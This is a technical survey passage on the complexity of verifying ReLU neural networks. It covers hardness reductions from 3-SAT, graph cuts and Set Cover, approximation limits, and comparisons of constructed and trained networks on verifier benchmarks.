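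Sälzer and Lange write that practical applications easily meet the requirements for hardness. This is true of the weight values, since almost any trained network has a negative weight and a positive one, which could serve as c and d in building hard networks. But the hardness comes from arranging the weights to encode a formula.

### Networks built from graph cuts

A second family of constructed networks is built from graphs instead of logic formulas. A *graph* is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by edges. A *cut* divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least k is a standard NP-complete problem.

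The network has one input per vertex and two ReLUs per edge, which together compute the distance between two inputs:

|xᵢ − xⱼ| = max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)

For a triangle, the network has six ReLUs and its output is

y = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|

Suppose the query allows each input to take any value from 0 to 1. When every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the vertices into two groups, and y counts the edges between the groups. The input (1, 0, 0) separates the first vertex from the other two and gives y = 2. No cut of a triangle has three edges, because two of the three vertices are always in the same group. Fractional inputs cannot give a larger y. If the largest and smallest inputs differ by r, the other two distances add up to r, so y = 2r, which is at most 2 because r is at most 1.

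The maximum of y equals the size of the largest cut for every graph. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short proof. If all inputs but one are fixed, y is a sum of V-shaped functions of the remaining input. This sum is convex, so it is largest on the interval from 0 to 1 at one of the ends, and moving the input to that end never lowers y. Doing this for each input in turn leads to a point with only zeros and ones, where y is the size of a cut. So y is never larger than the size of the largest cut, and it reaches that size at the point that encodes the largest cut.

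Starting from (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) in the triangle, the steps are:

| Step | Input | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | 1.4 |
| Move x₁ to 0 | (0, 0.2, 0.9) | 1.8 |
| Move x₂ to 1 | (0, 1, 0.9) | 2 |
| Move x₃ to 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |

The property "y ≤ k − 1" therefore holds exactly when the graph has no cut of k or more edges, so a fast complete verifier could be used to find the size of the largest cut quickly.

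This network needs no gadget to exclude the input ½, which caused the problem in the Reluplex proof, because every ReLU has a positive output weight. The output is therefore convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube. In the one-hidden-layer network for 3-SAT, the clause terms have negative output weights, so the maximum can lie in the interior. That network needs additional ReLUs to force each input to 0 or 1.

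The cut network is simple in that all its biases are 0 and its weights are 1, −1 and 0. But its ReLUs come in pairs, where one takes the difference between two inputs and the other takes the same difference with the opposite sign.

### Positive Cut and small input regions

The cut network still requires inputs between 0 and 1, because its output could otherwise grow without bound. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) remove this requirement in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They start from *Positive Cut*, their name for the problem of deciding whether a graph with integer edge weights, which may be negative, has a cut with total weight above 0.

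To show that Positive Cut is NP-hard, they reduce from a problem about density. Given a graph and a fraction a/b, that problem asks for a cut that contains more than a/b of all the possible edges between its two groups. The reduction joins every pair of vertices. A pair that was already an edge gets the weight b − a, and a new pair gets −a. (The published version multiplies both by b, which makes no difference.) If a cut separates s pairs, of which e were edges, its total weight is

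(b − a)e − a(s − e) = be − as

which is positive exactly when e/s > a/b.

For three vertices in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, and the fraction ¾, the two edges get the weight 1 and the missing pair 1–3 gets −3. Separating vertex 2 from the others gives a weight of 2, and separating vertex 1 or vertex 3 gives −2. The cut around vertex 2 is therefore positive, and its density is above ¾ because it contains both possible edges.

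The network is the earlier one with weights on the edges:

φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The question is now whether φ(x) > 0 for some input x. If a positive cut exists, φ is positive at the input with ones for one group and zeros for the other, because its value there is the weight of the cut. The converse needs a new argument, since φ is no longer convex when some weights are negative. Froese and his coauthors show that φ is linear as long as the order of the input values stays the same, so its value at any point is a combination of its values at cuts.

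In the example, the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) gives φ = 0.7 + 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.2. A threshold sliding from 0.2 to 0.9 splits the vertices into those below it and those above it. Between 0.2 and 0.5 it separates vertex 1 from the other two, a cut of weight −2. Between 0.5 and 0.9 it separates vertex 2, a cut of weight 2. Multiplying each weight by the length of its interval and adding the results gives −2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, which equals φ. So if φ is positive, at least one of these cuts must have a positive weight.

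Deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network φ has a positive output anywhere is therefore NP-complete. The corresponding verification problem is coNP-hard for any set of permitted inputs that contains some small ball. Since φ(λx) = λφ(x) for every positive λ, if φ is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to 0. Adding biases shifts this behavior from 0 to any chosen point z. The output φ(x − z) + t then exceeds the limit t somewhere in a small ball around z exactly when a positive cut exists.

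The proof using the network with 2n + m ReLUs and a margin of ⅓ had already settled the case of one hidden layer and one output for inputs from 0 to 1, although Froese and colleagues describe that case as previously open. Their result is new in allowing the permitted set to have any shape and be arbitrarily small.

This makes the query much closer to an ordinary robustness check, which typically allows a tiny box around one input. The network is still unusual because all its ReLUs switch exactly at z, so every one is unstable in every box around z, however small. In a network where no neuron's total is exactly 0 at z, a small enough box has no unstable neurons, and verification takes a single linear program.

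The same problem can be stated geometrically, without graphs. In any one-hidden-layer network with one output and no biases, the ReLUs with positive output weights define one *zonotope*, and those with negative output weights define another. A zonotope is a shape made by adding line segments, here one per ReLU. The network has a positive output for some input exactly when the first zonotope does not fit inside the second. Kulmburg and Althoff had already proved in 2021 that it is coNP-hard to decide whether one zonotope fits inside another, a problem that also arises in robotics and control. The translation applies to both trained and constructed networks, but it doesn't show which of the resulting zonotopes are hard to compare.

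### Robustness and Lipschitz bounds

Engineers often want to know how much a small change to the input can affect a network. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, compares three forms of this question, measuring a change by its largest coordinate:

- *Classification robustness*: every input within ε of x̄ gets the same label.
- *Standard robustness*: for every input within ε of x̄, the output is within δ of N(x̄).
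- *Lipschitz robustness*: for every input within ε of x̄, the output changes by at most L times as much as the input.

These properties are local because they concern a single point x̄. A global property has to hold around every point. Wurm concludes that the three local problems and global standard robustness are all coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

His reduction from 3-SAT handles the input ½ in yet another way, by making neither X nor "not X" true. The network first limits each input to the range from 0 to 1, which gives a value u. The literal X has the value 2 · max(0, u − ½), and "not X" has the value 2 · max(0, ½ − u), so at most one of them is positive and both are 0 at u = ½. The network adds the three literals in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and outputs the total over the m clauses.

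If the formula is satisfiable, the output reaches m. If not, at least one clause is 0 at every input, so the output is at most m − 1. The output is 0 when all inputs are ½. The network's outputs can therefore differ by more than m − ½ only if the formula is satisfiable, which proves that global standard robustness is hard. The local version is also hard, because the point with all inputs at ½ can serve as x̄, with ε = ½.

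For classification, Wurm's chain of reductions uses an infinite ε, so the permitted inputs need not be near x̄. Hardness for small distances follows from the Positive Cut network. If one class has the score φ(x − z), the other has the score 0, and ties go to the second class, then a small change to the input z can alter the label exactly when a positive cut exists.

The Lipschitz part of Wurm's proof contains an error. Wurm uses the same network with L = 2m − 1 and assumes that the output rises in a straight line from the center to each corner. But a clause with three true literals reaches its cap of 1 a third of the way there. For the unsatisfiable two-clause formula, L is 3, but the output just above x = ½ rises six times as fast as the input, so the bound fails even though the formula has no solution.

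The unweighted cut network, where f(x) is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges, provides a simple repair. Since f(λx) = λf(x) for λ ≥ 0, its steepest rise from 0 equals its maximum on the cube from −1 to 1, which is twice the largest cut. No other pair of points gives a steeper slope, because f(x) − f(y) is never more than f(x − y). Checking a Lipschitz bound, locally at 0 or globally, therefore means bounding the largest cut, so one hidden layer is enough for hardness. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that computing the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard for every ℓₚ distance. Virmaux and Scaman had shown this for Euclidean distance in 2018.

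People do want to check Wurm's properties on trained networks, but his 3-SAT network is less ordinary than the cut networks because it has several hidden layers devoted to limiting and doubling values. Wurm also points out that trained networks almost never have global classification robustness, which would require a strip of width ε between any two classes where both classes have exactly the same score. He considers such strips unlikely in a network of "natural origin" because usual training methods do not produce them.

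### Approximate answers

A fast method might be useful even if its answers were approximate. For robustness, the exact answer is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters its label, and a certified lower bound is a distance within which no change alters the label. If the smallest change has size 6 and the method certifies 2, the method is off by a factor of 3.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, study the smallest input change that alters a network's classification. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate its size to within a factor of 0.99 ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons. They measure size by the ℓ₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9.

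The reduction is from *Set Cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that every element is in at least one of them. The network has one input per set. Each input starts at 0, and raising it to 1 means choosing that set. The label changes when the chosen sets cover every element. If inputs can only be 0 or 1, the smallest change that flips the label equals the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that fast algorithms cannot approximate this size within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of elements.

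Fractions cause trouble here as well. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Any cover needs two sets. But if each input is ½, the values for every element add up to 1, at a total cost of only 1½. Weng and colleagues prevent this with the gadget

t = −max(0, δ − u) + max(0, u − 1 + δ)

where δ is 1 divided by the number of sets. It differs from the faulty Reluplex gadget only in the first minus sign. That sign makes t negative near 0, zero in the middle and positive only above 1 − δ, so a half-chosen set counts for nothing. The network then takes the largest t among the sets that contain each element, and the smallest of these results over all elements. The label changes if that number is positive. In the example, two inputs must exceed ⅔, so the smallest change is just over 4/3. In general it is the size of the smallest cover times 1 − δ, which is close to 1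 when there are many sets.

In this proof, n is the number of elements. The network also needs ReLUs for the sets and for computing the maxima and minima, so if n counted all the ReLUs, the approximation factor that the proof rules out would be a smaller multiple of log n. Computing the maxima and minima also takes more layers as the instance grows, so this network is less ordinary than the one-hidden-layer constructions.

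Weng and colleagues also give a stronger result about running time, which would rule out even some algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. ETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and the result about the factor 0.99 ln n does not depend on it.

Positive Cut excludes far larger factors, and with a single hidden layer. Consider a network with one input for each of n vertices and the output

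F(x) = φ(x) − 1 + max(0, x₁ − M)

with the label changing when F(x) > 0. At x = 0 the output is −1. If a positive cut exists, its weight is at least 1, and a change with a total size of at most n makes F positive. If none exists, φ is never positive, so x₁ has to rise above M + 1. A method that was always within a factor of M/n could tell these cases apart and would solve Positive Cut. Choosing M = 1,000n excludes a factor of 1,000. M can even be 2ⁿ, which takes only n + 1 binary digits to write, although a bias of that size would be very strange in a trained network.

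How well a fast method can approximate the largest output depends on the signs of the weights. In the unweighted cut network, a fast method can find an input that gives at least half the maximum, because a simple algorithm finds a cut at least half as large as the largest one. With negative edge weights, no such guarantee is possible. On inputs from 0 to 1, the maximum of φ is 0 if there is no positive cut and at least 1 if there is one. An estimate within any fixed factor would be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, which would solve Positive Cut. In their 2025 paper, Froese and colleagues state the general result that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* has a related result about the minimum of networks with one input and at most four neurons per layer.

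On trained networks, Weng and colleagues got much better approximations than these theorems might suggest. On small networks where Reluplex could find the exact smallest change, their lower bounds were within a factor of 2 to 3 of it and were computed more than 10,000 times faster. They also computed bounds for image classifiers with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons, within tens of seconds on one processor core. Without exact answers for those networks, they could not measure the approximation factor. The comparison with Reluplex measured a change by its largest coordinate, while the theorem uses the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. The theorem also concerns the worst case over networks, so good results on a few trained ones do not conflict with it.

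## Constructed and trained networks compared, 2017 to 2026

On trained networks, Weng and colleagues got far better approximations than the worst-case theorems allow. This may be because trained networks lack the features that make constructed networks hard to verify. We can compare the two kinds of network directly by measuring several of those features.

The one-hidden-layer network constructed from a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses has 300 ReLUs (2 × 50 + 200), the same number as each of the collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex.

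| | 3-SAT network | Collision-avoidance network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 300 | 300 |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 6 |
| Inputs | 50 | 5 |
| Connections into each ReLU | 1 or 3 | 5 or 50 |
| Nonzero weights | 1,000 | about 13,000 |
| Values of those weights | 1 and −1 | fitted to data |

### Weights and connections

The weights look very different, but this doesn't separate the two kinds of network reliably. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a trained traffic-sign classifier with about a million parameters, all of them binary. (It uses a sign function where the networks in the hardness proofs use ReLUs.)

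The 3-SAT network is also sparse, with only 700 nonzero weights out of a possible 50 × 300 = 15,000 in its hidden layer. Sparsity usually makes verification easier. In 2019, Xiao, Tjeng, Shafiullah and Madry reported in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that making trained networks sparser made some previously intractable queries tractable. Based on its connections alone, the 3-SAT network should be the easier of the two to verify.

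### Unstable neurons

In the 3-SAT network, every ReLU is unstable when each input ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives the range of each ReLU's total, where Lⱼ is again the sum of the three literal values in clause j.

| ReLU | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, ½ − xᵢ) | −½, at xᵢ = 1 | ½, at xᵢ = 0 |
| max(0, xᵢ − ½) | −½, at xᵢ = 0 | ½, at xᵢ = 1 |
| max(0, 1 − Lⱼ) | −2, with three true literals | 1, with three false literals |

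Every range includes negative and positive totals, except that of a clause containing both X and "not X", whose Lⱼ is never below 1. Such a clause is always true, so the reduction can delete it before building the network. A verifier that first looks for stable ReLUs will therefore find none among the 300. The cut networks also have no stable ReLUs, since xᵢ − xⱼ ranges from −1 to 1.

For a trained network, the share of unstable neurons depends on the range of inputs the query permits. A wide range can make many ReLUs unstable, while a small box around one image leaves most of them stable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake measured this in 2019 in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their verifier uses a mixed-integer program like the one described earlier, but omits a ReLU's switch when bounds on its total show that the ReLU is stable.

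Their largest image classifier had 107,496 ReLUs, of which an average of about 1,900 (less than 2%) could be unstable per query. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the average was about 300 out of 48,064. These networks had been trained to be provably robust, which tends to make neurons stable, so the figures do not represent trained networks in general.

The 1,900 potentially unstable neurons are a small share of the total, but they allow up to 2¹⁹⁰⁰ activation patterns, many more than the 2³⁰⁰ of the 3-SAT network. The bound from the earlier section, 2ᵏ linear programs for k unstable neurons, is therefore too large to be useful for either network.

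Two lines of work show that unstable neurons do slow verification down. Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards stability. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's total, the neuron is stable when both have the same sign, which makes their product positive. The added term is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

which falls as the product rises, so minimizing it pushes the bounds towards the same sign. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gain from sparser weights.

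Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a program called Relusplitter that does the opposite. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network still computes the same function. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose total t always lies between 1 and 3. It is always on and outputs t. But

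t = 2 + max(0, t − 2) − max(0, 2 − t)

so two unstable ReLUs and a constant can replace it. The property and the function stay the same, but the verifier has more cases to consider. Instability therefore depends partly on how someone has written the network down.

Unstable neurons alone do not make a query hard, however. Without its clauses, the 3-SAT network computes the sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all inputs. All 2n of the remaining ReLUs are unstable, but the maximum, n/2, is easy to find because each input can be chosen separately. The clauses make the query hard by linking the inputs.

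### Activation patterns

At a corner of the box, where every input is 0 or 1, the ReLU max(0, xᵢ − ½) is on exactly when xᵢ = 1. The on/off states of these n ReLUs give the corner's coordinates, so different corners have different activation patterns, and the network has at least 2ⁿ patterns. Each clause ReLU is on at a corner exactly when its clause is false.

With 50 variables, the network has at least 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. The two ReLUs that belong to the same input switch at the same place, so the network has 250 different switching boundaries. In 50 dimensions, 250 flat boundaries create at most about 2 × 10⁵³ regions, which limits the number of patterns to far below 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

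Trained networks also have far fewer patterns than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick studied this in 2019, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They proved that a network with N ReLUs, d inputs and random initial weights has on average at most about

(T·N)ᵈ / d!

patterns per unit of input volume, where T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are drawn. The bound does not depend on the number of layers. In their experiments the count stayed close to this growth rate during training, even when the networks had to memorize random data.

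With T set to 1 for illustration, a network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs would have about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns, which is few enough to explain why the collision-avoidance networks are manageable. With 50 inputs, the same formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁹, which is above the upper limit for the 3-SAT network. An ordinary network with as many inputs as a constructed one could therefore easily have more than 2ⁿ patterns. For image classifiers with thousands of inputs, the formula gives a number too large to be informative.

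### Distance from the threshold

The largest output of the 3-SAT network is n/2 for a satisfiable formula and at least ⅓ lower for an unsatisfiable one. With 50 variables, a verifier in practice needs bounds accurate enough to distinguish a maximum of 25 from one of 24⅔ or less.

Most current verifiers start with a *relaxation*, which replaces each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities. If the total t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the relaxation allows any output h that is at least 0, at least t and at most

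u(t − l)/(u − l)

This upper limit is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses it in describing the standard method. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, but it allows outputs that the network can't produce. If the resulting bound doesn't settle the query, a complete verifier picks a ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and computes new bounds for each. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

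On the 3-SAT network, the first relaxation never proves a query safe, so any such proof requires branching. For the two ReLUs that measure the distance between xᵢ and ½, the upper limits are (1 − xᵢ)/2 and xᵢ/2. These always add up to ½, so the relaxation allows a distance of ½ even when xᵢ is ½. With every input at ½, all the clause ReLUs output 0, as in the faulty 2017 reduction, so the relaxed output is n/2 for every 3-SAT formula, satisfiable or not.

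Many queries about trained networks can be solved without branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, searches for a violating input and otherwise relies on relaxed bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Only 544 of these were safe queries, compared with 1,982 for the best verifier, and the organizers counted 14 of its other answers as incorrect. But the competition understates how often simple bounds suffice, because the designers of some benchmarks had already removed the queries that such bounds can prove.

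The distance from the threshold depends on the query as much as on the network. An engineer can bring a trained network close to its threshold by enlarging the box of permitted inputs or tightening the output limit. When the limit equals the network's maximum output over that box, any further tightening makes a safe query unsafe.

### Verification times for trained networks

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid splitting on every ReLU. The program represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, which at first do not have to satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one at a time, using an extension of the simplex method for linear programs. Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated corrections to a ReLU fail.

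On the collision-avoidance networks, the number of nested splits always stayed well below 300. Running times still ranged from 1 second to 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for robustness queries, and some of the other queries did not finish. The networks all had the same size and architecture, so the number of ReLUs cannot account for the difference.

Tjeng and colleagues reported that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than the previous state of the art. They tested one digit classifier against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier found a change that caused a misclassification for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on all the others.

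By 2025, three verifiers had solved all 186 collision-avoidance queries listed by Kaulen and colleagues, each within the limit of 116 seconds. One of the three, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor. Eight years earlier, queries on the same networks had taken up to several days. Solving times fell even though the hardness theorem still applied to all three verifiers.

The strongest entry in 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Most networks in that track are trained, but some are constructed, and some use functions other than the ReLU.

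Larger trained networks are still hard to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 85% of the queries about a set of image classifiers with 1,750 ReLUs each. On two much larger CIFAR-100 classifiers, it solved 64.5% within 100 seconds. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excluded queries that simple bounds could prove, so the average query about those networks would be easier than the ones tested.

A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed for 2026 provides the clearest evidence that trained networks can be hard to verify. He trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out.

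| Images | Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger box led to fewer timeouts. The networks were trained separately for each box; for a fixed network, we would expect a larger box to cause more timeouts. Training for a larger box probably produces more stable neurons and simpler bounds, but it also lowers accuracy. Misclassified images need no search, since the original image already violates the property, but they explain only part of the gap. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate for the standard networks is still about 8%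 for the small box and about 2% for the large one.

A timeout shows only that one program did not finish within one limit, not that the query is hard in the sense of the theorems. A different branching rule might have been enough. Size alone can also stop a verifier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes about 4 gigabytes just to store its weights, and the bound calculation needs several times more. They partly avoided this problem by splitting the matrices between two graphics processors. The obstacle in such cases is the resources each case needs, whereas the hardness proofs are about the number of cases.

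### Formulas as a test for verifiers

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues built 48 safe and 48 unsafe networks from logic formulas. They knew whether each formula was satisfiable, so they knew the right answer to each query and could check verifiers for mistakes.

Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output, y₁, equals 1 minus the sum of the clause ReLUs, so at a corner of the box it is 1 only if every clause is true. The second, y₂, adds up the terms

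x − max(0, 2x − 1)

one for each input. Each term is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so requiring y₂ = 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1. The query is unsafe if some input gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.

The formulas have between 5 and 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable. With v variables and c clauses, a network has c + 2v hidden neurons, so the smallest has 15 and the largest has 1,152. The network computes the x in each term as max(0, x) to keep the layer uniform, and this ReLU stays active on all permitted inputs. At most c + v of the hidden neurons can therefore be unstable, which is seven eighths of them when there are six clauses per variable.

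Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on C code for these networks. These tools normally look for bugs in software, and they account for the rounding in every arithmetic operation. Each had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per query. The same benchmark contains trained networks, so the two kinds can be compared. The table shows correct answers for the two most successful tools, CBMC and ESBMC, and the average over all eight.

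| Networks | Queries | CBMC | ESBMC | Average solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from formulas | 96 | 41 | 16 | 7.6% |
| Trained, with a limit on how fast the output changes | 108 | 55 | 16 | 9.8% |
| Trained to approximate a polynomial | 96 | 45 | 6 | 6.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 3% |
| Trained to estimate probability densities | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The constructed networks fall in the middle. CBMC also gave 24 wrong answers on them and none on the trained networks in the table, so some of its 41 correct answers may be luck. Another tool, PeSCo, gave ten answers on the constructed networks, all wrong. ESBMC gave no wrong answers on any of the networks.

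The tools were failing on the arithmetic of even small networks, whether constructed or trained, so these results are weak evidence about logical difficulty. ESBMC solved all 12 networks with five inputs, four of those with eight inputs and none with 13 or more. A formula with 13 variables has only 8,192 assignments, which a computer can try in a fraction of a second.

Distance from the threshold may matter here too, but the evidence is weak. For each trained network with a bound on how fast the output changes, the benchmark contains six output limits, three safe and three unsafe. ESBMC solved only one of the queries with the two limits closest to the true maximum. The pattern did not appear on the polynomial networks, although ESBMC solved only six of those queries.

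### Neural network verifiers on the same construction

Manino also submitted 100 networks of this type to the verification competition, whose entrants are designed for neural networks and mostly ignore rounding. Kaulen and colleagues describe the underlying formulas as random 3-SAT, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, solved all 100 queries in 2025. The best verifier did better on these constructed networks than on the trained CIFAR-100 classifiers.

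A fairer comparison is with safeNLP, a benchmark of two trained networks that classify sentences. Each also has a single hidden layer, with 128 ReLUs and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP queries, of which 433 are safe and 647 unsafe.

| Verifier | Constructed, safe (of 50) | Constructed, unsafe (of 50) | Trained, safe (of 433) | Trained, unsafe (of 647) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 433 | 647 |
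| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 425 | 645 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 | 338 | 644 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 331 | 647 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 340 | 636 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 | 172 | 176 |

PyRAT and nnenum each proved more than three quarters of the safe queries about the trained networks, but only 18% of those about the constructed ones. We would expect this difference because the first relaxation fails on safe constructed queries, so they always need branching. CORA shows the opposite pattern, so the difference depends on the verifier. The time limits and network sizes also differ between the two benchmarks.

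A seventh entry, SobolBox, samples the inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. On the constructed networks, it solved ten queries and received 33 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers. Random sampling works particularly poorly on these networks because the violating inputs are isolated corners of the input box, and a random point has no chance of landing exactly on one.

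### How hard the formulas were

The perfect scores do not show that constructed networks are easy to verify in general, because a network can be no harder than the formula it encodes, and a modern 3-SAT solver handles random formulas with 100 variables almost instantly. Manino designed the benchmark to catch bugs in verifiers, not to be too hard for them.

The unsatisfiable formulas in the set of 96 are easy because of how they are constructed. Manino and colleagues start from the contradiction "X₁ and not X₁" and repeatedly replace a clause C with two clauses, (C or X) and (C or not X), where X is a variable that C does not contain. Each step can be undone because the two new clauses together imply C, so a formula with c clauses has a proof of unsatisfiability with only c − 1 steps.

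A verifier can follow the short proof on the network by splitting the ReLUs max(0, 2x − 1) in the order of the proof's replacements, which form a tree with one branch per clause. Each branch restricts the variables of one clause to the halves of their ranges where the clause's literals are closer to false than to true. The condition y₂ = 0 forces those literals to be exactly 0, so the clause's ReLU outputs 1 and y₁ is at most 0. The remaining ReLUs need no splitting. The relaxed upper limit for max(0, 2x − 1) is x, so no term of y₂ can become negative and offset another.

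The largest of these formulas has 144 variables and 864 clauses. Trying every assignment would take about 2 × 10⁴³ cases, but branching in the right order takes 864 cases. The verifier still has to find a good order, and it may not find one even though a short proof exists.

However, Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that proofs that combine clauses in this way almost always need exponentially many steps for large random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses per variable. Networks built from such formulas, with many more than 100 variables, would be a harder test than either benchmark.

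## 2025 and 2026: hardness with few inputs or few neurons per layer

All the reductions described so far need one input for every variable, vertex or set, so they leave open whether verification is easy for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. Researchers settled most of this question in 2025 and 2026. Having few inputs makes verification easier if the network also has few layers, but without a limit on depth, verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer.

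### Listing the regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between on and off along a flat boundary, where its total is 0. With two inputs, the boundaries are straight lines. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight on/off patterns of three ReLUs. In general, n boundaries in d dimensions create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

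regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n boundaries. If d is fixed and n grows, this is roughly nᵈ/d!.

The network is linear inside each region, so a verifier can list the regions and solve one linear program in each. Froese and colleagues extend this method to deeper networks. Their algorithm lists the regions of the first layer, cuts each along the boundaries of the second layer, discards pieces with no interior, and repeats the cutting for each later layer. With h hidden layers of at most n neurons, it finds at most about nʰᵈ regions. The table gives this upper limit for two networks with 300 ReLUs, the second of which has the same layers as a collision-avoidance network.

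| Inputs | One hidden layer of 300 ReLUs | Six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 45,151 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Solving one linear program for each of 2 × 10¹⁰ regions takes about 230 days at one millisecond per program. But for any fixed number of inputs and layers, the running time is polynomial in the size of the network, so verification with those numbers fixed cannot be NP-hard unless P = NP.

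### Why the exponent matters

A running time of nᵈ is polynomial for every fixed d, but each additional input multiplies it by n. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in at most

f(d) · sᶜ

steps, where s is the length of the instance, f can be any function of d, and c is a constant that does not depend on d. The earlier bound of 2ᵏ · sᶜ has this form, so verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unstable neurons.

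*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* contains such an algorithm for a related problem, deciding whether a ReLU layer maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, and for five inputs the first factor is only 7,776. The paper left open whether verification with one hidden layer has a similar algorithm.

Froese and colleagues showed in 2025 that it very probably does not. Their argument relies on *Clique*, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to each other by edges. Trying every set of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm with parameter k. Clique is the standard hard problem in the class *W[1]*. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if every problem in that class can be reduced to it in a way that makes the new parameter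 depend only on the old one. A fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for Clique, and most theorists believe that none exists. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

The cut networks have one input for every vertex of the graph, so they do not prove W[1]-hardness in the number of inputs. Such a proof needs a network with only about k inputs, even if the graph has a million vertices.

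### Finding a clique with k inputs

The reduction starts from a version of Clique in which every vertex has one of k colors and the clique must contain one vertex of each color. The network has one input per color, and its value determines which vertex of that color is chosen. For example, a graph could have two red vertices numbered 1 and 2, two green ones numbered 4 and 8, and two blue ones numbered 13 and 21, with edges 1–4, 1–13, 4–13, 2–8 and 8–21.

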